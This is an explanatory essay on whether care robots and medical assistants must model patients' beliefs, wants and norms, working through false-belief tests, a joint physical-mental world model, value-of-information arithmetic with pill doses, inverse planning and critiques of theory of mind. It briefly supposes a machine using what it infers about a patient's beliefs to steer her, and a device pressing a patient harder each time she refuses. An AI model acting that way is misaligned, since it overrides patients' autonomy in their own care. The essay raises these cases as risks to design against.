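# Service robots and medical assistants that ignore what people believe, want and find appropriate

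## Service robots, medical assistants and the mental states they meet

Service robots fetch, carry and clean for people outside factories. Medical assistants are chatbots, prompting devices and robots that advise, remind or help patients. Both have to interact with people, whose actions depend partly on what they believe, want and consider appropriate, and no camera or microphone records these mental states.

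*Mental World Modeling* (Fei and Zhao, 2026) introduces its argument with a kitchen scene. A woman leaves her mug on the table and looks away, and someone moves it to the cabinet. A robot in the room has tracked the mug the whole time and correctly represents where it is. If the robot represents only objects, it predicts that she will go to the cabinet, but she goes to the table, where she left the mug. The paper describes such a machine as one that "predicts the wrong action for the right-looking scene". She loses only a few seconds over a mug, but if the object were her pill box, she might find the table bare, conclude that she had taken her tablet and tidied up, and miss a dose.

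### The machines

The International Organization for Standardization's robotics vocabulary, ISO (2021), defines a service robot as a robot in personal or professional use that performs useful tasks for humans or equipment. An earlier edition's definition also excluded industrial automation. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, still classifies robots by the job they do, as its *Definition Service Robots 2026* explains. In plain terms, a service robot does useful work for people outside industrial production. The IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* put 2025 sales at almost 250,000 professional robots and 34.2 million consumer robots, counting only a sample of 238 suppliers.

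Most of the consumer machines do household chores. About 25 American hospitals use Moxi, a mobile robot that can handle objects, and at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles three of them move linen, medicines and patients' belongings, according to World Journal's *「嗨，我是Moxi」25家醫院採用護士助理機器人*. PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* (2026) describes other hospital robots that carry specimens to the laboratory or move empty beds between floors.

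Medical assistants are harder to count because many of them are only software. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025) gives Wysa as one example, a chatbot designed to offer cognitive behavioural therapy and emotional support. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT also becomes a medical assistant whenever someone types in a symptom and asks what to do. The category excludes the clinic staff who are also called medical assistants. It also excludes surgical robots, although the IFR counts them as medical robots, because they work on the patient's body under a surgeon's direction, whereas a reminder or a piece of advice has an effect only if the patient decides to act on it.

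### What the sensors miss

A world model is a system's internal model of its surroundings, which it uses to predict what will follow from an action. In August, Diligent Robotics (2026) began rolling out a second version of its Moxi robot with a "Robotic World Model" for navigation and task completion. The company's founder, Andrea Thomaz, described hospital hallways as "full of fast-moving people, doors, and carts, all in tight spaces". Her description fits Fei and Zhao's complaint that existing world models treat people as just another kind of moving object. Treating people this way is reasonable for avoiding collisions in a corridor. But Fei and Zhao point out that a model of an apartment can include the kitchen and every route to it without representing who believes that the medicine is in the kitchen or who is anxious about taking it.

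Those missing items are mental states: beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, degrees of trust and views of what is appropriate. They shape behaviour, but nobody can observe them directly. Researchers have not agreed on one list. *Transferring Adaptive Theory of Mind to social robots* (Bianco and Ognibene, 2019) collects five such lists. One includes only intentions, desires and beliefs, while others add percepts, values or bodily feelings. Norms are shared expectations about which actions are appropriate in a role, place or relationship, so only an individual's view of a norm is a mental state.

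Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states to others and to use them to explain and predict behaviour. Psychologists first studied it systematically in primates and then in children, according to *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (2026). Wimmer and Perner introduced the standard test in 1983. A child watches one character put an object somewhere and leave. A second character then moves the object, and the child says where the first character will look for it on returning.

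The best-known version, the Sally-Anne task, uses two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, Anne moves the marble to a box, and Sally returns. The child is then asked where Sally will look for it. A child who says "the basket" distinguishes Sally's false belief from the facts, while one who says "the box" makes the kitchen robot's mistake and reports where the marble is. Sally's belief must be false for the test to work, because if Anne had left the marble in the basket, both children would have given the same correct answer.

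Bianco and Ognibene describe robots that passed tests of this kind by working out what the person could see. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) applies that principle to a home robot. The robot updates its own record of the room from its camera, then uses the parts of that record within the person's field of view to update its estimate of what she believes. When she comes home after many objects have moved, the robot can compare its record with that estimate to find where they differ.

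The method has a weakness in medical use, because people forget what they saw and learn things by being told. A difference between the records also doesn't show who is wrong. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) treats false beliefs as part of a wider problem, in which the user and the robot disagree about the state of the world, and sometimes the robot will be wrong.

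Engineers often describe acting under such uncertainty as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The machine can't observe the true state of the world directly, so it uses incomplete evidence from its observations to keep a running estimate of how probable each possible state is. For each available action, it predicts the result in each of those states and evaluates how good or bad that result would be. It takes the action that is best on balance, then updates the estimate when the next observation arrives. ("Markov" means that the current state already contains everything from the past that matters for the future.) The field calls the running estimate a "belief", which is confusing here because it is the machine's estimate, not what the woman in the kitchen thinks. Robotics has mostly used the hidden part of the state for physical unknowns, such as an object behind a door,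 but Fei and Zhao also include the woman's mental state.

### The claim and its origin

Hao Fei, of the University of Oxford, and Yiran Zhao, of the National University of Singapore, argue that a service robot must work out when someone is confused, losing patience or hinting at a need for help. A medical assistant, they say, must take into account a patient's beliefs, fears, trust and perception of the risks. They cite their own tests of eight language models, all of which predicted human decisions less well without the part dealing with mental states.

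The word "must" implies both a prediction that a system which ignores mental states will get people's behaviour wrong, and a recommendation that the machine be designed to work those states out for itself. A reader can accept the prediction and reject the recommendation, because a robot that cannot tell whether the woman saw her mug move could ask her, announce the move aloud, or avoid moving mugs.

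Fei and Zhao write that a controller closing a robot's fingers around a cup does not need to represent anyone's beliefs, but a household assistant does, in order to decide whether handing over the cup would be helpful, intrusive or rude. They expect modeling mental states to be worth the added complexity when three conditions hold together: the person perceives only part of the situation, the person's state of mind changes which action is right, and the machine's action has a meaning beyond its physical effect. They do not claim to reproduce private experience, only to approximate mental states well enough for the task.

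Fung and colleagues at Meta described a forerunner of this idea, the "mental world model", which is an AI agent's representation of the mental states of its users or of other agents. Its main components are beliefs, goals, intentions and emotions, and elsewhere in the paper they add cultural norms and social relationships. In one of their examples, one person in a conversation wrongly believes that an object is in a certain place, and another knows it isn't there. The model should detect the discrepancy and predict what the mistaken person will do.

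The review *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) credits Fung and colleagues with the formal definition of mental world models. Fei and Zhao add a single simulation in which physical and mental states change together, so that moving a medicine bottle changes both where the bottle is and what the patient thinks. The term is still used loosely. *Beyond Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for the continuous simulation of one individual's inner life, which is closer to psychology than to robot planning.

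### Three ways to misread a person

A *misread belief* is an error about what the person thinks is true. A man takes his morning tablet, forgets, and by eleven is sure he still has to take it. His dispenser has logged the dose correctly and gives no alert, because nothing is due. He takes a second tablet from a spare packet in the bathroom.

A *misread want* is an error about what a person wants. Fei and Zhao mention an older adult who refuses a reminder because it signals a loss of autonomy. A device that treats her refusal as a timing problem will repeat the reminder ten minutes later, signaling that loss again.

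A *misread norm* is a system's error about what a person considers appropriate. For example, a smart speaker reminds a woman to take her antidepressant and names the drug while her neighbours are sitting at the table. The device is right that she has forgotten a dose that is due and that she wants to take it, but she unplugs it because she finds the announcement inappropriate in front of them.

A patient who skips a tablet may think it is harmful, want to stop a side effect, or dislike taking it in front of colleagues. The log records the same missed dose in each case, but the sensible response is different.

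### From misreading to harm

Fei and Zhao argue the safety point from examples and give no count of incidents. Their clearest case is a robot that silently puts away a misplaced medicine bottle. This is physically efficient but unsafe if the user does not know why the bottle moved. The robot has created a false belief rather than just overlooked one, since the user will now look where she left the bottle. Whatever she does when she can't find it follows from the robot's wrong action.

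A robot can also err by doing nothing. In an example from *MindPower* (2025), David's mug was moved to the dishwasher while he was out. The robot infers that he still thinks it is on the table, fetches it and hands it to him. In *MindHelper* (2026), the robot stays silent about a false belief until that belief blocks what the person is trying to do. This seems right for mugs and apples, because few people would put up with a machine that corrected every harmless mistake. With medicines, though, the same rule could withhold help from the person who most needs it. If a woman wrongly believes that she has taken her tablet, the belief doesn't block anything she is trying to do, so the robot would say nothing.

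People misplace their trust in a robot when they misunderstand what it does. World Journal reports that a patient at Cedars-Sinai asked after surgery whether the robot Moxi could come back to say hello. Her request is harmless unless she also assumes that Moxi has noticed her pain and will tell a nurse. An assistant that does not estimate what she expects from it cannot detect that she is waiting for help that nobody has called.

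The remaining danger is that the patient loses control over her own care, as when a device puts more pressure on her each time she refuses. Fei and Zhao think the strongest use of their approach is deciding when a machine should not act on its own. If it is unsure about consent, distress or who is responsible, it should ask, defer, escalate or present options. Better inference is not enough to protect the patient, because a machine could use what it knows about her beliefs to steer her. In the paper's opening example, Alice has hidden a gift, knows that Bob doesn't know where it is, and points him towards the kitchen to keep the surprise.

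Several kinds of evidence bear on the claim. A formal argument can show that a purely physical model must fail under stated conditions, but not how often those conditions arise. Clinical studies measure how patients' beliefs and wishes relate to their behavior, usually with no machine involved. Benchmarks compare a system's inferences with known answers in scripted scenes. Experiments with people can test whether better inferences lead to better help. Field studies record what happens on wards and in homes, where many other things vary at once. A case report can document a harm and suggest its cause, but it can't show how often such harms occur.

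## Theory: how a correct physical model leads to the wrong help

Liu and colleagues write the forecast of a purely physical world model as P(S′ | S, A), the probability of each possible next state S′ given the current state S and a physical action A. The state contains only attributes such as position, size and material. Because the action is an input, the model can predict how a bottle will tilt and where the tablets will roll if a patient lifts it off a shelf, but not whether she will lift it. *World Models Should Prioritize the Unification of Physical and Social Dynamics* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that physical world models in general struggle to forecast which actions people will choose, or why.

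A designer can add a simple rule about what people want to the robot's physical model, for example that they want whatever they reach for. The rule works as long as the person and the robot have the same information, but it fails when a patient reaches for her pills because she has forgotten that she already took them.

### From one joint state to the next

Fei and Zhao replace such rules with four steps, beginning with a joint state that has a physical and a mental part. The physical part covers roughly what a sensor could pick up: objects, people's bodies and visible behaviour, who or what is touching what, and conditions such as light and noise. It would include a patient's frown but not her worry, which belongs to the mental part. The mental part covers each person's beliefs, attention, goals, intentions, emotions, dispositions, norms and obligations, the attitudes and roles that connect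 people, and the mood of the gathering.

The simulator holds this whole state, but a person in the scene knows only part of it, so the second step works out a partial view for one person, whom Fei and Zhao call the target. What she perceives depends on her position, line of sight and hearing range, and she interprets it according to her role, earlier beliefs and relationships. Her view includes her guesses about other people's minds, and these can be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, Jack is crying. Alice knows that he expected a prize and infers that he is disappointed, while Bob knows that someone has just saved Jack from danger and infers that he is relieved.

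False beliefs enter the model at this step, which is easy to get wrong. *Social World Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model closely related to Fei and Zhao's and gives an example of the failure. Evelyn puts a persimmon in a basket, Amelia visits the garden and leaves, and Evelyn then moves the persimmon to a bucket. The software that turned this story into a structured record gave Amelia the full state of the garden, including the move she had missed. Although the system's record of the persimmon was correct throughout, it wrongly answered "bucket" when asked where Amelia thinks Evelyn will look.

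In the third step, the target acts on her view alone. Fei and Zhao write her choice as P(action | view), leaving out the true state, so the model can represent someone who walks confidently to an empty table. Each action has a physical part, such as a movement, a look or an utterance, and a mental part, which is what it means, such as a request, a comfort or a threat. "You've had your tablet" can be a reassurance or a reproach, even when the words and tone of voice are the same. Fei and Zhao treat the two parts as aspects of a single action, because a meaning can reach someone only through something perceptible.

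The last step is the joint transition, which predicts both halves of the next state:

P(next physical, next mental | state, action) = P(next physical | physical, mental, movement) × P(next mental | physical, mental, movement, meaning)

The first factor includes the current mental state because other people in the room will react according to their own goals, and their reactions move things. It leaves out the meaning of the action because an intention to comfort someone moves nothing until it becomes a word or a touch. The second factor includes all the variables.

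A robot moves a medicine bottle to the cabinet, once while the patient is watching and once while she is asleep. The purely physical model correctly forecasts in both cases that the bottle will be in the cabinet. In the joint model the two cases differ, because the patient ends up with a true belief about where her medicine is only when she was awake for the move.

Writing the transition as a product has a drawback that Fei and Zhao do not discuss at length. Both factors use the same inputs, but neither uses the other's result, so the patient's next state of mind cannot depend on how the physical step turned out. If the robot might knock the bottle over, the formula gives her the same chance of being alarmed whether it falls or not. Her alarm can reflect the fall only one step later, when she sees the bottle on the floor. This delay hardly matters when steps are short, but it matters more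 for a planner that looks only one step ahead, as Fei and Zhao's test system, MENTIS, does.

A model also has to represent forgetting explicitly. If it updated people's beliefs only when they perceived something new, it would still represent the man with the dispenser as remembering his morning tablet after he had forgotten it. Liu and colleagues include memory as a separate part of the state, with its own update rule. Fei and Zhao instead let beliefs summarise the relevant past, which can work if the transition allows a belief to fade.

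### What the argument proves

Fei and Zhao support the joint state with a short proof. If two situations are physically identical but differ in someone's state of mind, and she would act differently in them, a model that includes only the physical state must make the same prediction for both, so it will be wrong about at least one. Likewise, if two patients both want their pills and know where they are, but only one can reach the shelf, a model that includes only their mental states will be wrong about at least one of them.

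The proof is sound, but it shows only that the physical state at one moment is not enough to predict how a person will act. Suppose a robot records who was in the room each time an object moved, and has learned from experience that people who were absent go back to the old place. It could predict that the woman in the kitchen will go to the table without a variable called "belief". Fei and Zhao themselves describe a mental state as a compact summary of the history that matters for what someone will do. An explicit belief is one way to supply the missing information, and a convenient one when the relevant history took place out of the robot's sight, for instance when a daughter rang to say she had moved the pills.

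The proof is also about predicting what a person will do, but a robot has to choose how to help. Two states of mind can lead a person to act differently and still call for the same help.

### What knowing her mind is worth

Fei and Zhao address this with a quantity from decision theory, the value of mental-state information. They define it in words. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and an expected utility is the average over possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The value of mental-state information is the expected utility of the best action when the robot knows the joint state, minus the expected utility of the best action when it knows only the physical state. With *m* for the person's state of mind, *s* for the physical state and *a* for the robot's action, this becomes:

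Value = Σₘ P(m | s) · maxₐ U(a, s, m) − maxₐ Σₘ P(m | s) · U(a, s, m)

In the first term, the robot learns the person's state of mind and then picks the best action for it, while in the second it has to pick one action for all possible states of mind.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A patient has taken today's dose. She reaches towards a high shelf where her pills and a glass stand together on a tray. With probability 0.2, she wants the pills because she wrongly believes that she has not taken the dose. With probability 0.8, she only wants the glass. The robot can hand down the tray or remind her that she has already taken the dose.

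| Robot's action | She has forgotten her dose (0.2) | She wants the glass (0.8) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand down the tray | −100 | +5 | −16 |
| Remind her | 0 | −2 | −1.6 |
| Do whichever suits her actual state of mind | 0 | +5 | +4 |

The −100 stands for a double dose and the −2 for the annoyance of an unneeded reminder. A robot that knew what she was thinking would remind her in the first case and hand down the tray in the second, averaging 4. A robot that is unsure but has the correct probabilities does best to remind her every time, averaging −1.6. The difference, 5.6, is the value of knowing what she is thinking.

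A robot with no variable for her belief treats the reach as a sign that she wants something on the tray and that getting it will do her good, so it expects +5 from handing the tray down. It hands the tray down every time and averages −16, which is 14.4 worse than the robot that was unsure whether she was mistaken. Most of the loss in this example therefore comes from leaving out the possibility that she is mistaken, and much less from not knowing whether she is. A designer could recover the 14.4 by building in the fact that patients sometimes forget their doses, even if the robot can't tell what a particular patient believes.

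The figure of 14.4 depends on how the robot gets its scores. A system with no concept of belief would learn from thousands of such scenes that handing over the tray ends badly one time in five, and it would learn to give reminders. Averages alone would lead it to the right policy, but the scenes it learned from would include overdoses.

How often patients forget matters just as much. With these scores, handing down the tray is the better choice if the probability of a false belief is below 7/107, or about 6.5 per cent. Below that threshold, the robot without the belief variable does the same thing as the unsure robot, so leaving the variable out loses no points. Above it, the loss grows by more than a point for every additional percentage point of forgetting. The value of knowing what the patient believes is greatest at the threshold, about 6.5 points, and falls to zero when she is certain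 to have forgotten or certain not to have, because the robot then has nothing left to learn.

The scores also depend on other mental states. A reminder scores 0 in the first column only if she believes it. If she distrusts the robot and takes the pills anyway half the time, that score becomes −50 and the average for reminding drops to −11.6. Reminding is still better than handing down the tray, but its advantage shrinks from 14.4 to 4.4.

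Now suppose the robot can take the glass off the tray and hand it to her, leaving the pills on the shelf. This scores +5 if she wants the glass and 0 if she wants the pills, since she then has to ask for them and the mistake is discovered. Handing over the glass is at least as good as any other action in both cases. It averages 4, the same as with perfect knowledge, so the value of knowing her mind is zero. In general, the information is worth nothing if one action is best, or equal best, for every state of mind the person might be in, because the two terms of the formula are then equal. Otherwise it is worth something. Fei and Zhao make this point when they write that the gap is small where physical feasibility nearly determines the next action. They do not discuss cases like the glass, where her belief strongly affects what she does but hardly affects what the robot should do, because the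 robot has a safe option.

### Reading beliefs and wants from behaviour

Where the value isn't zero, the robot needs probabilities for what she thinks and wants, which some representations of the mind do not supply. Fung and colleagues describe a person's mental state in text, including her beliefs about the physical world. A sentence such as "she thinks her dose is still due" can't be weighed against −100 until someone assigns it a probability.

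Inverse planning supplies the number. Planning goes from beliefs and wants to actions, and inverse planning goes backwards, by asking which beliefs and wants would have made the observed action a sensible one. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed it as an account of how people understand one another. The backward step uses Bayes' rule:

P(belief, want | action) ∝ P(action | belief, want) × P(belief, want)

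The last factor is how likely each combination of belief and want was before the action was observed. The factor before it is how likely a person with that combination is to act this way. Multiplying the two for each combination, then rescaling the results to add up to 1, gives the updated probabilities.

The robot can use this rule to interpret a glance from the patient at the shelf. Suppose she would look at the pills with probability 0.9 if she thought her dose was due and 0.3 if she wanted the glass, and would otherwise look at the glass. If she looks at the pills, the two products are 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so the probability that she has forgotten rises from 20 to 43 per cent, and the robot should remind her. If she looks at the glass, the products are 0.02 and 0.56, so the probability falls to about 3 per cent, and the robot should hand down the tray. A robot that follows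 this policy averages 0.32 instead of −1.6. This single unreliable cue provides about a third of the value of full knowledge of her mind. A small number of patients will still glance at the glass and then take a second dose.

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) tested whether people's own judgements follow this pattern. They showed 16 people short animations of a hungry student on a campus with two parking spots, where Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks might park. In the best-known scene, the student leaves his office and sees the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, turns back and goes to the Korean one.

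Viewers concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find a Mexican truck behind the building, though there was none in the scene. If he had liked Korean food best, he would have stopped at the first truck, and if he had liked Lebanese food best, he would have stayed at the second. Walking takes effort, so the detour makes sense only if he was hoping for something that wasn't there.

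The researchers' model performs the same reasoning in three stages. It calculates what the student can see from each point on his path, updates his beliefs accordingly, and then scores each possible action by how well it serves his wants given those beliefs, with a small penalty for every step. The model allows for him occasionally taking an action that isn't the best one. Across 73 scenes, its estimates had a correlation with the viewers' ratings of 0.91 for what he wanted and 0.78 for what he had believed, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

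The comparison relevant to Fei and Zhao's claim is with a reduced version of the model that assumed the student always knew where every truck was. As expected, its correlation for beliefs was about zero (−0.02), but its correlation for wants also fell, from 0.91 to 0.72. If the student had known all along that there was no Mexican truck, he would have had no reason to go round the building, so the reduced model cannot explain the detour that told the viewers most about his tastes.

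Baker and colleagues also fitted a formula with no mental states in it, which predicted the viewers' ratings directly from the student's movements. It matched their judgements of belief almost as well as the full model (0.77), but did badly on wants (0.62). Some apparent mind-reading can evidently come from surface cues. However, the formula needed ten weights fitted to the data, and its predictions fell into two clusters, while people's judgements were more finely graded.

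In another experiment, 176 people saw the path someone took between three food carts, but not the carts themselves. They knew the walker's order of preference and had to work out where each cart was. The full model again reached 0.91, and the version without false beliefs reached 0.63. An assistant could use this kind of inference when its own record is wrong. If a patient looks in the cupboard and leaves straight away, the pills probably aren't there, even if the robot's record is different.

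These correlations measure agreement with onlookers' judgements, and the student was a triangle on a screen with no real tastes to check against. The study shows that inverse planning resembles human judgement. Baker and colleagues note that this judgement may be wrong, since people may assume that others act rationally in settings where they don't. They expect the method to be most accurate for simple movements towards things like food. They also left out five of their original 78 scenes because no rational walker would have taken those paths, though a confused patient may well do so.

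### When a false belief looks like a want

Something similar to the drop from 0.91 to 0.72 can happen in care, with unpleasant results. For example, a patient with a failing memory wants one tablet a day, as prescribed, but on half of her days she forgets that she has taken it. On two afternoons the robot sees her reach for the pills after its log shows the dose as taken. The robot starts with a 95 per cent probability that she wants one tablet a day and a 5 per cent probability that she wants two.

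Suppose the robot assumes she knows what is in the log. Someone who wanted only one tablet would then rarely reach for another, say with probability 0.05, while someone who wanted two would do so with probability 0.9. Each reach multiplies the odds that she wants two by 18. After the second afternoon the robot is 94 per cent sure of it.

If the model allows for her forgetting, a patient who wants one tablet will reach for another with probability 0.475, because on half of her days she thinks the tablet is still due. Each reach now multiplies the odds that she wants two tablets by only 1.9, and after two afternoons the probability that she wants two is 16 per cent.

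The first robot misread what she believes and therefore misjudged what she wants. It might fetch the second tablet to be helpful or report her for misusing her medicine. In either case, the designers would not think to look for the error in the log, because the log is accurate. More observation makes the error worse, since the robot treats every further lapse as confirmation of what it thinks she wants.

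Treating her lapses as random carelessness doesn't solve this. Many systems that infer preferences assume that people usually choose well and make occasional random mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites Evans and colleagues' finding that this assumption can fail because human errors are systematic. Random mistakes cancel out over time, but a system can mistake a repeated error for a preference. Evans and colleagues responded by using Bayesian methods to estimate what a person wanted while also detecting particular biases, such as short-sighted planning or giving too little weight to the future.

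### What behaviour alone cannot settle

That remedy works because the designer has decided in advance which errors are possible. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what happens if the designer doesn't. They describe a person by a reward function, which scores everything she might do in each situation, and a planner, which is whatever process turns those scores into behaviour. The planner contains all her rationality and all her errors. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer the reward function and the planner from it.

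The paper assumes that the observer already knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. Even then, the observer can't recover what she wants, because for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof, which the paper calls trivial, is to choose a planner that produces the behaviour no matter what the rewards are.

Three extreme explanations fit the behaviour of the patient who takes a second tablet exactly as well as the ordinary one, which is that she wants to stay well and forgot she had taken the first. She may want nothing and be following a fixed routine. She may want to do exactly what she does at each moment, including taking the double dose, and choose perfectly. Or she may want the opposite of everything she does and always choose the worst way of getting it. Watching her for another year would not show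 which explanation is right, because all four predict the same behaviour.

Most of the paper argues that an observer cannot rule out these three implausible explanations by preferring the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce a given planner and reward function. The extreme explanations are among the shortest, because a program for each needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. The ordinary explanation takes a longer program because it has to spell out the patient's actual wants and weaknesses. Reversing both the wants and the planner in the ordinary explanation gives another that fits equally well and is about equally simple. A robot that adopted this reversed explanation would work against everything the patient cares about.

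The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. The paper acknowledges this and limits the result to "reasonable" languages, a term that nobody has managed to define. The simplicity result is therefore less secure than the one-line proof, which needs no such restriction.

Using an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that the potential loss is large. Whatever a helper does, some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour makes the helper's shortfall from the best possible result at least half as large as the worst shortfall any helper could have under any reward function. This is a worst-case result and doesn't show how a typical robot would do with a typical patient. But it does show that an observer can predict a person perfectly and still have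 no idea how to help them. A test that scores a system on how well it forecasts people's decisions, as Fei and Zhao's does, therefore measures an ability that is necessary for helping but not sufficient.

### What narrows it down

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a designer has to add normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that no amount of observation could establish. They note that people constantly judge each other to be irrational and often agree about it, which suggests that humans already share many of these assumptions.

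Baker and colleagues' model assumes that people act roughly sensibly given what they believe, which is a strong assumption but a fair one for someone crossing a campus to get lunch. Morão Patrício and Jamshidnejad (2022), in *Mathematical Models of Theory of Mind*, object that an earlier version of the model has no place for emotions, personality or bias, and that its test scenes are far simpler than real encounters. They built a model for socially assistive robots that includes all three, and fitted it separately to each of 15 volunteers. This looks like an improvement for patients who are frightened or in pain, but a richer model of a person takes more evidence to fit, because each new kind of error it allows is another possible explanation for the same behaviour.

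The most useful evidence is about the patient's beliefs and comes from something other than the action in question. In the food-truck study, a display showed viewers what the student could and could not see at each step, so they did not have to guess his beliefs from his path alone. A robot can likewise track what the patient has seen, but it cannot track what she has forgotten, so the obvious course is to ask her. If she says she hasn't had her tablet today and the log shows she has, the robot learns that she is mistaken without having to infer it from her reach. With the scores in the pill example, asking is worthwhile if she answers truthfully and the question annoys her by less than 5.6 points.

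In *Human-Oriented World Model*, Hou, Mou and colleagues (2026) propose a way to keep track of such evidence, in a conceptual framework they have not yet tested. It stores the person's own belief separately from the system's estimate of it, so that a patient's certainty that her dose is due is not confused with the robot's uncertainty about whether she believes this. It also records the source and arrival time of each report or correction. They warn that several interpretations of one recording rest on the same evidence, so three conclusions drawn from a single video of her at the shelf should not count as three pieces of evidence.

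Armstrong and Mindermann's proof applies to speech as well as reaching, because answering a question is also behaviour. Her answer helps only if the designer assumes that people generally mean what they say. Most people would accept that assumption, but it doesn't settle every case. If she says that she wants one tablet a day and then reaches for a second, someone has to decide whether to give more weight to what she said or what she did. Almost everyone would go by what she said if the tablets were a heart drug, but if they were painkillers and she was having a bad day, her reaching for another may be better evidence of what she wants.

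## Theory: arguments against having machines infer minds

Inverse planning works backwards from a person's behaviour to the beliefs and wants assumed to have produced it. The roboticist Malte Jung thinks this is a poor foundation for social robots. In *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* he attributes three assumptions to the usual approach: that meaning forms in a person's head and is then expressed as behaviour, that an observer can recover it only by inference, and that the behaviour and its context already contain everything the observer needs. The false-belief test relies on all three, since the child watches the dolls from outside and never interacts with Sally.

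### Finding out by taking part

Jung draws on conversation analysis, which studies how people make themselves understood from one turn to the next. On this account, a raised hand becomes a greeting only when the other person waves back. If she stops walking instead, the two have to sort out what is going on. Similarly, people say "thank you" mainly because the situation calls for it, and a listener can answer properly without detecting any gratitude.

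A robot built on this idea would act both to help a person and to see how she responds. When the patient reaches for the high tray with her pills and her glass on it, the robot might move its gripper slowly towards the glass and watch her. If she lowers her arm, it carries on, and if she keeps reaching past the glass, it stops and asks what she needs. Its designers would train it to notice whether her movements respond to its own and to recover from misunderstandings, without giving it a variable for what she believes.

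Jung's proposal is so far a conceptual outline. One of the closest working examples he gives is a 2016 study by Sadigh and colleagues, in which self-driving cars took account of how their own movements would change what other drivers did. But those cars predicted the other driver's response from a reward function fitted to human driving, which is an estimate of what drivers want. The contrast with a POMDP is also smaller than it sounds, because a POMDP planner will choose an action for the information it brings if that information is useful enough. Jung says he does not mean to dismiss theory of mind, but he expects robots built mainly on it to reach a plateau in the social situations they can handle.

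Probing works when the person's response reveals a mistake in time. A patient who wrongly thinks her dose is due will take the tray and thank the robot, giving it no sign that anything is wrong. The woman in the kitchen was looking away when her mug moved, so there was no exchange to repair. Jung's approach is least suited to false beliefs like these, because people who hold them have no reason to object. It is best suited to cases where a machine misreads what people want or behaves inappropriately, since they often show their displeasure.

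Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, gives an engineering reason for keeping an explicit record of what people think. He argues that nobody can safely extrapolate from the tests a large neural network passes to untested cases. He compares this to a multiplication program that looks up its answers in a vast table of unknown origin, where 120 correct answers would not show that the next one will be right. He therefore wants machines to hold an explicit "common ground" with each user, covering mental and social facts as well as physical ones. A robot that had learned its give-and-take purely from practice would not meet his standard. The language models on which Fei and Zhao tested their approach would also fail it, because Worden wants the common ground built in conventional or symbolic software.

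*Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, a draft by van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025), takes a middle position, recommending that machines follow scripts and shortcuts by default and reason about mental states only when a script runs into a problem. In their example, an office worker gets up to open a window because a colleague asked, notices that the colleague is sitting closer to it, and only then wonders why. This takes less computation than constant inference and is probably closer to what people do, but the problem can be hard to notice. A patient reaching for her pills looks ordinary unless the robot checks its log of doses, and that check is already a small piece of false-belief tracking.

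### Whose behaviour sets the standard

Elmadagli and Renoux (2026), in *Theory of Whose Mind?*, want social robotics to abandon the concept of theory of mind. They argue that psychologists defined it partly by what they thought autistic children lacked, then treated the supposed lack as evidence that everyone else had the ability. They cite findings that many autistic people pass false-belief tests, that plenty of non-autistic people fail them, and that parents and teachers do not rate autistic people as better socially adjusted when their scores improve. Language explains some of the failures. Deaf children with native-signing parents develop typically on these tests, while those in hearing families without native signers are delayed.

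Elmadagli and Renoux also rely on the "double empathy problem", a term from the autistic scholar Damian Milton. He argued that autistic and non-autistic people have trouble understanding each other, so the difficulty is not a defect on one side. Later research that Elmadagli and Renoux cite found that non-autistic people misread autistic people's mental states from their body language. If designers take non-autistic behaviour as the norm, a robot will misread autistic people in the same way.

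Elmadagli and Renoux agree that robots must manage false beliefs and take other perspectives to collaborate. They want that work to continue without the name "theory of mind", so a robot could still keep track of who saw a mug move. They reject the idea of a single standard of social intelligence, which the field has taken largely from Western, able-bodied and neurotypical people.

Their criticism does bear on the probabilities that inverse planning needs. In the earlier example, the robot assumed that a patient would glance at the pills with probability 0.9 if she thought her dose was due and 0.3 if she wanted the glass. Suppose those figures came from non-autistic volunteers, and an autistic patient looks at each object half the time, whatever she wants. Her glance then gives no information about her intentions, and the robot would do best to remind her every time, averaging −1.6. Instead,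 whenever she looks at the glass, the robot estimates a 3 per cent chance that she has forgotten and hands down the tray. The true chance is still 20 per cent, so it averages −16 on those occasions and −8.8 overall. Using her glance therefore makes the robot's help much worse for her than ignoring it would, although the same cue improved its help for other patients.

Designers can reduce this error by fitting the model to the individual, or by letting autistic users say what their behaviour means. Elmadagli and Renoux also ask researchers to consider whether an apparent inability in autistic and intellectually disabled children is really disinterest or resistance. The question applies equally to dementia care. A man with dementia who pushes away a tablet may have forgotten what it is for, or he may not want it, and a robot designed to expect confusion will tend to interpret either as confusion.

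An autistic user is usually the best judge of whether a machine has misread him. A person with dementia, however, may be just as sure that she has not had her tablet when she has, and respecting her way of communicating does not make a second dose safe. The neurodiversity critique is a good reason not to treat every refusal as a symptom, but it gives no reason to stop checking for false beliefs.

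### Reading emotion from faces

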